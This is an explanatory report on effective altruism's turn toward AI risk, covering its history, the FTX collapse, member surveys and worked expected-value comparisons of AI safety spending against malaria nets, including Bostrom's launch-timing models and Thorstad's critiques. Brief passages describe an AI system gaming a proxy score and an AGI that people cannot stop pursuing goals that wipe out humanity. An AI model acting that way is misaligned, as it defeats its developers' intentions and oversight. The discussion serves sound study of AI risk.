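# Effective altruism and artificial intelligence: the case for cautious development

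## What effective altruism is and how it came to AI

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then act on the answer. It developed in Britain and the United States in the late 2000s and focused first on global poverty. Many members later came to think that advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, and that preventing one is among the best things anyone can do. They have paid for research on the problem, taken jobs at the companies that build the technology, and argued in government for more caution. This work has brought the movement considerable influence and, more recently, open hostility from the Trump administration.

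### The definition

Effective altruism has no official definition, but the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, has one that comes close. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford and one of the movement's founders, led the drafting. The version for the general public describes effective altruism as using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the result. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019), written for philosophers, splits this into two projects. The intellectual project is to work out, using evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given unit of resources. The practical project is to use those findings to try to improve the world.

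This definition does not require anyone to give anything up. MacAskill left sacrifice out partly because the movement's leaders wanted it out (in a 2015 survey of them, 80 per cent were against including it and 12.5 per cent in favour), and partly because people of almost any moral outlook can join a project, whereas a claim about what everyone owes would put many of them off. But most of the ordinary members who answered a 2017 community survey thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation (56.5 per cent of 1,843 respondents), while 37.7 per cent thought of it as an opportunity. The definition calls for maximising the good that each pound or hour does, but leaves open how many pounds and hours a person should give.

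In MacAskill's definition, "good" provisionally means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. Suppose two worlds contain the same people and differ only in who has which life, so that Ann in the second world is exactly as well off as Bob was in the first, and Bob is as well off as Ann was. Under this definition, the two worlds are equally good. A child's nationality or distance from the donor therefore has no bearing on how much her life counts.

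Effective altruists accept theoretical models and careful argument as evidence, as well as randomised trials, in which researchers assign a treatment by lot and compare the results. Critics sometimes suppose that effective altruists trust only trials, a position MacAskill calls naive. One of his examples of a question that no trial can settle is the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. A movement that accepted only trials could have recommended malaria nets but might never have turned to AI. Accepting other kinds of evidence allowed effective altruists to consider AI, but it also led them to conclusions that are much harder to check.

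### Expected value, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruists call comparing whole problems in this way, such as malaria against AI, cause prioritisation. It usually means comparing a fairly certain benefit with a very uncertain one. They mostly do this by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose a donor can pay for a programme that will certainly save 10 lives, or for research with a 1 per cent chance of saving 5,000 lives and a 99 per cent chance of saving none. The research has an expected value of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 lives, five times that of the programme, even though it will almost certainly save no one. Many people who accept this example hesitate when the chance shrinks to one in a billion and the stakes grow to match, and effective altruists have long disagreed about whether that hesitation is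 justified.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists hold that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be a great many of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that also includes disasters from which humanity would recover. Longtermists care especially about existential risks because an existential catastrophe could not be undone.

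AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Even a very capable system can fail at this, for instance by raising a score that its designers chose as a rough stand-in for what they wanted. AI safety, which includes alignment, is the wider field of research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI.

### From a drowning child to three causes

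The movement's usual starting point is an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. An AFP explainer, which The Standard of Hong Kong carried in October 2026, summarizes it. Reasonable people agree that it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that they should therefore also give up larger comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference.

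Singer's argument gives people a reason to donate but much less help in choosing where. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how effective charities are. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told AFP that evaluators until then had looked at things like overheads and executive pay, while GiveWell and others wanted to know how much good an organisation was doing. In 2009 MacAskill and a fellow Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Its staff tried presenting the pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and MacAskill reports that presenting it as an opportunity worked far better. By 2019 more than 3,500 people had signed, promising over $1.5 billion across their lifetimes.

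Effective altruism existed as a movement before it had that name. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, wanted a joint parent organisation, and on 3 December 2011 seventeen people involved in it voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. "Effective altruism" then became the name for the whole movement.

Richard Chappell, a University of Miami philosopher and proponent of effective altruism, told AFP that its three big causes were global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which he called "the most controversial one". The same reasoning connects all three. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, distance doesn't justify neglecting someone. Many effective altruists think species doesn't either, and longtermists say the same about when someone is born. For 2016 alone, MacAskill credits the community with protecting 6.5 million children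 from malaria with insecticide-treated bednets and sparing 360 million hens from cages. He also credits it with helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. These are an advocate's figures, but they give an idea of the range of the community's work.

AI has not replaced effective altruism's other causes. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

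### How AI came in

The worry about AI is older than effective altruism and came from a neighbouring movement. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, gave "existential risk" its standard definition in a 2002 paper and founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. In the United States, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Through the 2000s he warned that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and he wrote at length about how to reason without fooling oneself. His readers became the rationalist community, whose main forum is the website LessWrong.

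Effective altruists and rationalists overlap heavily in membership and ideas, as the AFP explainer in The Standard notes. Both groups reason in probabilities and treat preventing human extinction as a top priority. Rationalists aim to think well and effective altruists to do good, and in principle someone could pursue either aim without the other. The overlap also appears in people's careers. Ord, who co-founded a pledge against poverty, went on to work at Bostrom's institute, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was among the leaders who endorsed the Centre's definition of effective altruism.

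For years, the people who evaluated charities kept their distance from the people who worried about AI, even though the two groups overlapped. Karnofsky is the best-documented case, and he matters because of the money he later helped to direct. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) granted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but it did not regard the Singularity Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky gave them a full answer.

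Karnofsky began *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* with the Institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a numerical measure of outcomes that it acts to maximize. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world to that end, and people will not be able to stop it. What humans value is a tiny part of what a machine could pursue, so unless its designers take great care, they will give it a function whose pursuit wipes out humanity. Someone must therefore work out a theory of "Friendliness" before the first AGI arrives.

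Karnofsky thought that this skipped important steps and that the proposed remedy was dangerous. Even if the Institute had a formal argument that its AGI was Friendly, and a hundred of the world's most able people had checked it, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. The programmers might have the wrong values in mind, have formalised the right ones badly, or have given the machine a faulty model of the world. By the Institute's own reasoning, any small error of this kind would probably be fatal, and nobody would have run an experiment first.

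His other main objection relied on a distinction between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it. An agent works out which action scores best and then carries it out. Karnofsky believed that an AGI could stop after the calculation and would be far safer if it did. He thought people should expect this by default because nearly all software already worked that way. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless were unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the sensible response was to stop them from launching unsafe agents. AI companies have since built and sold many agents. His opponents were more accurate about what developers would do, although his reply to them is still partly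 persuasive.

Karnofsky had doubts about the Institute as an organisation, and he rejected the popular argument that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of its being right was enough reason to fund it. He noted that prominent people at the Institute rejected that argument too. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and took the criticism well. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, or mistaken but never clearly answered in writing. Even in this critique, Karnofsky called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

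In the *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky says that most of what he knows of Karnofsky's opinions comes from the Effective Altruism Summit, an early gathering of the movement. Karnofsky replies that he is interested in global catastrophic risks and sees no point in treating existential risks as a separate category.

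By September 2016 Karnofsky had changed sides. He explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that his most important question had always been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons for calm and weren't bothering to argue for them. The tool-agent distinction was his best candidate for such a reason. Then he got to know AI researchers better, saw how people received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and heard reports of an AI safety conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held in Puerto Rico in 2015. He concluded that the experts he had been deferring to did not exist, because no academic field was devoted to the problem.

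Two further changes had the same effect. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, had been doing its own investigations of causes, judging them by importance, neglectedness (how little others were already doing) and tractability (how much progress extra money would buy). Most of the causes that excited effective altruists, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, did well on these criteria, so Karnofsky began to treat the community's enthusiasm as a useful signal. He also lost some of his faith in feedback loops (trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting) after finding a number of people in the history of philanthropy who got important things right mainly by thinking.

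If the experts have no refutation, one reason for dismissing the risk is gone, but that alone doesn't show that the catastrophe is likely. Karnofsky was not certain that he had been right to change his mind. Still, Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders, and he describes his turn from sceptic to advocate as a major factor in its decision to work on AI.

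In August 2015, Elon Musk and Bostrom sat on a panel about the dangers of advanced AI at the movement's Effective Altruism Global conference, held at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Musk helped create OpenAI later that year.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the founding idea of the 2009 pledge as treating charity and ethics like a maths problem. Lechterman similarly explains the movement's appeal to engineers, software developers and entrepreneurs by the fact that they already make decisions based on data. It probably helped that programmers could use their existing skills to work on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Many adherents went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing, as Forlini puts it, both that AI could advance humanity and that it could do great harm. Some in the movement took longer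 to accept the new cause. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that he had found it "a little bit off-putting" at first, though he now thinks he was wrong.

### The FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a few years the best-known effective altruist. He said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away, a plan the movement calls earning to give. His FTX Foundation, launched in February 2021, made grants to several of the movement's organisations, and he was an early investor in Anthropic. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the foundation shut down. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

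People still dispute whether the fraud had anything to do with the ideas. Someone who cares only about expected value can talk himself into enormous gambles with other people's money. But three years before the collapse, MacAskill had written that effective altruists would clearly not want to commit to an obligation to maximise the good where doing so would violate someone's rights. The movement nevertheless made Bankman-Fried its public face.

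The movement grew steadily until 2022, then stopped growing. The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* also describes a subtler harm, a lingering "PR mentality" in much of the movement that makes people too cautious about defending unpopular views. By late 2026 Robinson was claiming a recovery. "We're on an up right now," he told AFP, citing attendance at the New York conference. The report in Khaleej Times gives no attendance figure, and attendance at one event would be weak evidence anyway. The movement's own survey drew about 40 per cent fewer responses in 2024 than in 2022, which is consistent with a slump but doesn't cover the two years since.

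### Who belongs

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8 per cent were men and 26.3 per cent women, and 75 per cent identified as White. The average age was 32.4, up from 27.4 in 2014. Among those who named a university, about 30 per cent had attended one ranked in the top 25 and almost 80 per cent one in the top 200. Politically, 70 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right, while 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian. Forlini remarks that this profile is easy to caricature as elitist. The figures describe only the people who chose to answer, and the survey's organisers suspect that less committed members are less likely to answer.

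A better survey wouldn't settle the matter, because there is no agreed test of membership. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, and Robinson's Centre supports it without directing it. MacAskill's definition describes two projects but doesn't specify how involved in them a person must be to count. Someone can give a tenth of her income to bednets for twenty years without ever calling herself an effective altruist. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told AFP at the New York conference that the movement is "values-based" and "not an identity-based movement". Many adherents see it that way, which means that affiliation depends on what people say about themselves.

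Dario and Daniela Amodei have both distanced themselves from effective altruism despite their close ties to it. Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of the movement, but he was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and once shared a home with Karnofsky. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she doesn't "identify with that terminology" and thought the term a bit outdated. Some effective altruists found her answer evasive. She is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy (Fortune, 2025). She has elsewhere compared her position to sharing parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party. People do hold such positions, but after FTX, anyone in the industry also had an obvious reason to avoid the label.

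From here on, this report calls a person an effective altruist only if they say they are one, and otherwise describes their connection to the movement. Applying the label to everyone who has signed a pledge or taken a grant would hold people answerable for views they may not have, but it would also be wrong to leave out clear connections because someone denies being an effective altruist. Karnofsky counts as one, since he wrote in 2016 that he identifies as part of the community. Dario Amodei does not, but he was an early signer of the movement's best-known pledge and is the brother-in-law of one of its leading figures. Musk has never joined, but he spoke at one of the movement's conferences and called MacAskill's 2022 book a close match for his own philosophy.

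## The argument for putting AI risk first

By the time Karnofsky changed his mind about AI, his organisation was judging causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. These criteria alone are little help in choosing between a bigger cause and an easier one. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, worked with staff at Bostrom's institute to turn them into quantities that can be multiplied together. Depending on the inputs, AI risk can rank well ahead of malaria or far behind it.

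### Good done per extra dollar

A donor wants to know how much good one more dollar would do. That is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, splits it into three ratios. Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents. The middle terms cancel:

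good done / extra dollar = (good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks each doubling of the money spent on a problem solves roughly the same share of it. If so, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good in a $10 million field as in an equally important and tractable $1 billion one.

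To apply this to AI with illustrative numbers, suppose that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone (real estimates range from far below to far above that). Solving the whole problem would then cut extinction risk by one percentage point. Suppose also that the field already has $1 billion, and that doubling this would solve 1 per cent of the problem. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives that 1 per cent figure as an example for problems on which progress is slow. On these assumptions, another $1 billion would cut extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points.

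The formula has known weaknesses. 80,000 Hours admits that anyone can make a cause look better by defining it narrowly, since "malaria" will score higher than "global health" just because malaria is one of the best parts of global health. It also calls tractability the hardest ratio to score, because doing so requires predicting what research will achieve. Other people may also have neglected a problem for good reasons, such as that it is hopeless. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

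A cause also becomes less neglected as it attracts funding. Karnofsky found that no academic field existed for AI risk, which counted in favour of funding work on it, but each new grant makes the next one a little less valuable. If spending grew a hundredfold and nothing else changed, the next dollar would do a hundredth as much good. An argument for funding AI safety in 2015 therefore doesn't automatically hold in 2026, although faster progress in AI might have raised the other two ratios since then.

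### Counting only people alive today

The case for AI safety need not depend on caring about the distant future. About 8 billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance that they all die by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.0001). If that cut costs $1 billion, it works out to $1,250 per life saved in expectation.

GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that its top charities save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets). Its *Our Top Charities* page still gave the same figure for nets in August 2026. In the example, AI work therefore saves lives at about a quarter to a third of the cost of the best-evidenced charities GiveWell can find, even though the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

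Suppose instead that the same $1 billion reduces the risk by 100 times less, or 0.0001 percentage points. It then saves 8,000 expected lives at $125,000 each, and malaria nets save more than 20 times as many lives per dollar. AI work matches nets if it reduces the risk by about 0.002 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a given research programme achieves more or less than that, and nobody will find out by waiting, because a world that survives looks the same whether or not the programme helped.

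Donors can check much more when they fund malaria nets. Researchers have run many good studies of nets, and the charity monitors what happens to the nets it hands out. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports more than $1 billion of earlier commitments to GiveWell's recommendations and, on GiveWell's estimates, over 100,000 lives saved. GiveWell calls its estimates highly uncertain, but they could be wrong by a factor of three or four without the money being wasted, whereas an error by a factor of 100 in the AI example reverses the answer.

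GiveWell's figures are averages over past grants, and the next billion dollars would probably save fewer lives per dollar. In its illustration, a charity spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and the next $2 million elsewhere, at $8,000. This favours AI in the comparison, at least if spending on AI doesn't have similarly diminishing returns. But counting life-years instead of lives would narrow the gap, because most of the people malaria kills are children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person alive.

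### Counting future people

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has around 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, over 10 trillion possible lives are lost for every second humanity delays settling them. If people could also live as simulations on star-powered computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second. Speeding up technology by even a moment would seem to do more good than anything else a philanthropist could do.

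Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, and he shortens their instruction to "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic policy would change the date of space settlement by years or decades at most. If the settled future lasted a billion years and were equally good throughout, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of its value, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. If the future lasted longer than that, reducing the risk by one point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, which is the figure Bostrom gives.

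The argument relies on future lives being worth living, and MacAskill has since asked how good the future would be as well as whether there will be one. It also treats creating a happy person as a gain of the same kind as saving one. Many people reject that because they think it is good to make existing people happy but don't particularly want to create new happy people, and the arithmetic gives them no reason to change their minds.

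MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, defend a more general claim that they call strong longtermism. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defines it as the view that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. They argue that the expected number of future people is very high, even on conservative estimates, and that all the consequences of an action matter, whenever they happen. Thornley's *Summary* of the original paper distinguishes an axiological version, about which actions have the best consequences, from a deontic version, about what people ought to do. So someone could accept that working on AI safety does the most good but deny that anyone has a duty to do it.

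Most attempts to influence the year 3000 may fade or go wrong. Preventing extinction is the clearest exception, because extinction is permanent.

Counting future people greatly lowers the cost per life saved in the worked example. In 2013 Bostrom described a future he considered modest, in which humans never leave Earth and about 10¹⁶ more people live. The smaller risk reduction, one in a million for $1 billion, would save 10¹⁰ of those lives in expectation, at ten cents each, compared with $125,000 each when only present people are counted. Thorstad (2023) reports in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Greaves and MacAskill reached a similar figure, 14 cents a life, for the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s. When the cost per life is this low, a longtermist hardly needs to know how effective the research is, as long as it helps at all.

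But the standard arguments may support less than some longtermists want. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that these arguments establish a minimal form of the view but not a more expansive one, and they reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. That fits the formula above, which gives the value of the next dollar but not how much of the world's money should be spent the same way.

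### When delay is worth it

Advanced AI might save a great many lives by speeding up medicine, so slowing it down could cause deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose that each year of delay forgoes 6 million lives that AI would have saved, which is 0.075 per cent of the world's 8 billion people. If only present people count, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, only if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.075 percentage points.

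Six million is an illustrative figure for the deaths AI would prevent each year, and possibly a low one, since it is roughly a tenth of the 62 million people who die annually (about 170,000 a day). If AI would prevent every death, the break-even cut in risk rises to almost 0.8 percentage points for each year of delay. For a longtermist who expects a billion good years, a cut of 0.0000001 percentage points would make up for a year's delay, because that delay loses only a billionth of the future.

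Longtermism therefore favours caution only when it makes people safer. A delay achieves nothing if safety researchers learn nothing during it, and could make matters worse if it hands the lead to a more reckless developer. Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, waiting is worthwhile only while the proportional rate of safety improvement exceeds the background rate of risk from some other catastrophe. If a safe AI would protect humanity from engineered pandemics, even someone who cares only about survival shouldn't wait for ever.

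Speed is even more important on person-affecting views, which hold that an action is good or bad only because of what it does to particular people, as Bostrom noted in 2003. If nobody alive today will live to see humans settle other star systems, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which is terrible but comparable to other tragedies such as poverty and disease. But if medicine might stop ageing within their lifetimes, people alive now have a great deal to gain, and many of them will miss it if progress is slow. They have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

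### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom returns to that trade-off in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because not building it is also deadly.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97 per cent. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence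 would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold drops to 33 per cent.

That model offers a choice only between now and never. In the next one, safety work reduces the risk while people wait. Call the starting risk p₀ and the rate at which it declines r, and let m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

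or immediately, if that comes out negative. The formula is easier to understand as a stopping rule: wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), then launch. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the rule is to launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. If it removes half each year, the rule is to hold out for about 3 per cent, because another year's wait achieves so much more. The table gives some of the resulting waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

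| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
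| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is slow but not useless. The length of the wait also depends on other assumptions. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the wait for a 50 per cent risk that shrinks by 1 per cent a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls back to zero.

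This model assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, which deserves more scrutiny than the paper gives it. That rate implies 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting, but the true figure is about 62 million, because most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die this year. At the true rate, if safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk a year, the rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, not 19. The true rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correction matters most for short delays.

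Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time needed to develop artificial general intelligence from any pause before its developers deploy it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use its help. He suggests this burst might last weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of fairly quick progress and then a long slowdown. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and sometimes to hurry beforehand to reach that point sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment, and Bostrom notes that competition may leave a leading developer only a few months to pause.

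He also finds that the best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, is not persuaded. He is 58, which under the model should make him more impatient than most, but he worries that an AI apocalypse could kill him before he is 65. He reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible, and he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

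That overstates what Bostrom recommends. He draws no policy conclusion from the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and warns that the paper leaves out future generations altogether. In the online discussion of the paper, he replied that the person-affecting stance is not the one he would endorse all things considered. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless told readers to "go for it" in the heading he gave the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. The two Bostrom papers don't contradict each other. In 2003 he argued that total utilitarians should put safety first and that people with person-affecting views should also care about speed, and in 2026 he worked out how much speed they should want. A supporter of caution who counts only present people needs to believe that a delay would improve safety substantially. If she also counts the distant future, almost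 any improvement in safety would justify the delay.

### What if the risk never goes away?

The expected value of the future depends on how likely humanity is to reach it. David Thorstad, the philosopher who reported the 14-cent estimate, therefore argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely undermine their own case for preventing it.

His simplest model, taken from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. If humanity survives this century, it gets v now, a (1 − r) chance of another v in the next century, and so on, which adds up to v/r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, so the expected value of the future is (1 − r) × v/r. That is only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

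Suppose this century's risk is cut by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, while the risk in later centuries stays the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, and surviving it is worth v/r, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Because the gain does not depend on r, halving a 20 per cent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 per cent one, and even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than one century's value. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also means that people who survive this century will probably not last long afterwards.

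If a donor can buy a fixed number of percentage points of risk reduction rather than a fixed fraction, pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it. Removing one percentage point is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century as when it is 20 per cent. Assuming that life improves over time helps the case less than one might hope. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's risk of 20 per cent by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. Without such growth, even a 10 per cent cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

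One century's value is still large. If v is 8 billion people living for 100 years and the total risk is 20 per cent a century, then in Thorstad's model the $1 billion that cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points gains 400 million life-years, at $2.50 each. Counting only present people, with 40 years left apiece, gave 32 million. Thorstad puts good global health charities at about $100 a life-year, so AI safety is far cheaper in this example. With the cut that is 100 times smaller, it costs $250 a life-year, which is more than the charities cost. Counting future people makes AI safety about 12 times as cost-effective here, compared with more than a million times in the ten-cent calculation.

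Thorstad's other paper applies a similar correction to a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. In their most favourable model, a life-year cost between 12.5 cents and $5. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, but it could still die out from another cause. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the money also reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, or between $13 and $50 with a total risk of 1 per cent a century. The same correction can be applied to AI safety, since saving people from AI is worth less if a pandemic later kills their descendants.

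The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself before it learns not to, and that those that survive this period may be safe for a very long time. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century then gives us an expected 1,000 more centuries. If each century has value v, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains 200fv, compared with fv if the risk never fell. If the later risk is one in a million, the gain is 200,000fv.

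The reply works only if the danger passes quickly and almost completely. The 200fv falls to about 83fv if the danger lasts five centuries and to about 4fv if it lasts 20 centuries, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would rescue the argument but doubts that we are in one.

Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could counter new weapons, help countries avoid war and steer humanity away from other disasters. If so, getting AI right would lower every later risk, which Thorstad's simple model doesn't allow a single century's work to do. This gives longtermists a coherent reply, but it makes their astronomical numbers depend on a prediction about what superintelligence would do for thousands of centuries, and there is very little evidence for that prediction. Someone unsure about it can still weight it by its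 probability. A 1 per cent credence in the version with a one-in-a-million later risk adds about 2,000fv to the expected value, so nearly all of the value comes from a scenario they think is unlikely.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Many people stop trusting expected value at this point. If value has no upper limit, an expected-value maximiser will give up any certain benefit for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives in return. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give his story, he can promise enough lives to outweigh it. It seems clear that you should keep your wallet. If so, a one-in-a-million chance of protecting 10¹⁶ future people may not justify letting someone die of malaria today.

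Effective altruists often reply that an AI catastrophe isn't that unlikely. But a donor should care about the chance that her money prevents a catastrophe, which is much smaller than the chance that one happens. In the example above, the catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, but the whole $1 billion has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it.

Small chances of making a difference are also common in ordinary life. A malaria net costs about $6, and saving a life takes about $5,500 worth of nets, so each net has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of saving someone. People don't consider it fanatical to buy one. However, the charity hands out millions of nets, so some will almost certainly save lives. Donations to AI safety don't average out in this way, because they all affect the same future. If the whole field cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, there is a 99.9 per cent chance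 that all the donors together make no difference to whether humanity survives. Nets are therefore the better choice for a donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped someone.

The best argument for tolerating some fanaticism is that the alternatives are strange too. Swapping a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million looks like a good trade. The swap can then be repeated, with each chance 1 per cent smaller than the last and each prize 1,000 times larger. After about 2,000 swaps, the result is a one-in-a-billion chance of something unimaginably good. Anyone who rejects that result has to refuse one of the swaps, and so hold that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance. Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off has this consequence, and no cut-off seems better than one just above or below it. Neither side has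 an answer that most philosophers accept.

In practice, the case for AI safety depends heavily on how much the spending reduces risk. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, AI safety compares well with other causes even when only present people count, and a donor can support it without deciding what to do about Pascal's mugger. If the cut is one in a million, AI safety does worse than other causes for present people, and only the vast number of possible future people could justify putting it first. Thorstad observes that his corrections matter here too. A preference for safer bets is hard to defend if AI safety can save a life for ten cents, but much easier to defend if counting future people makes it only 12 times as attractive.

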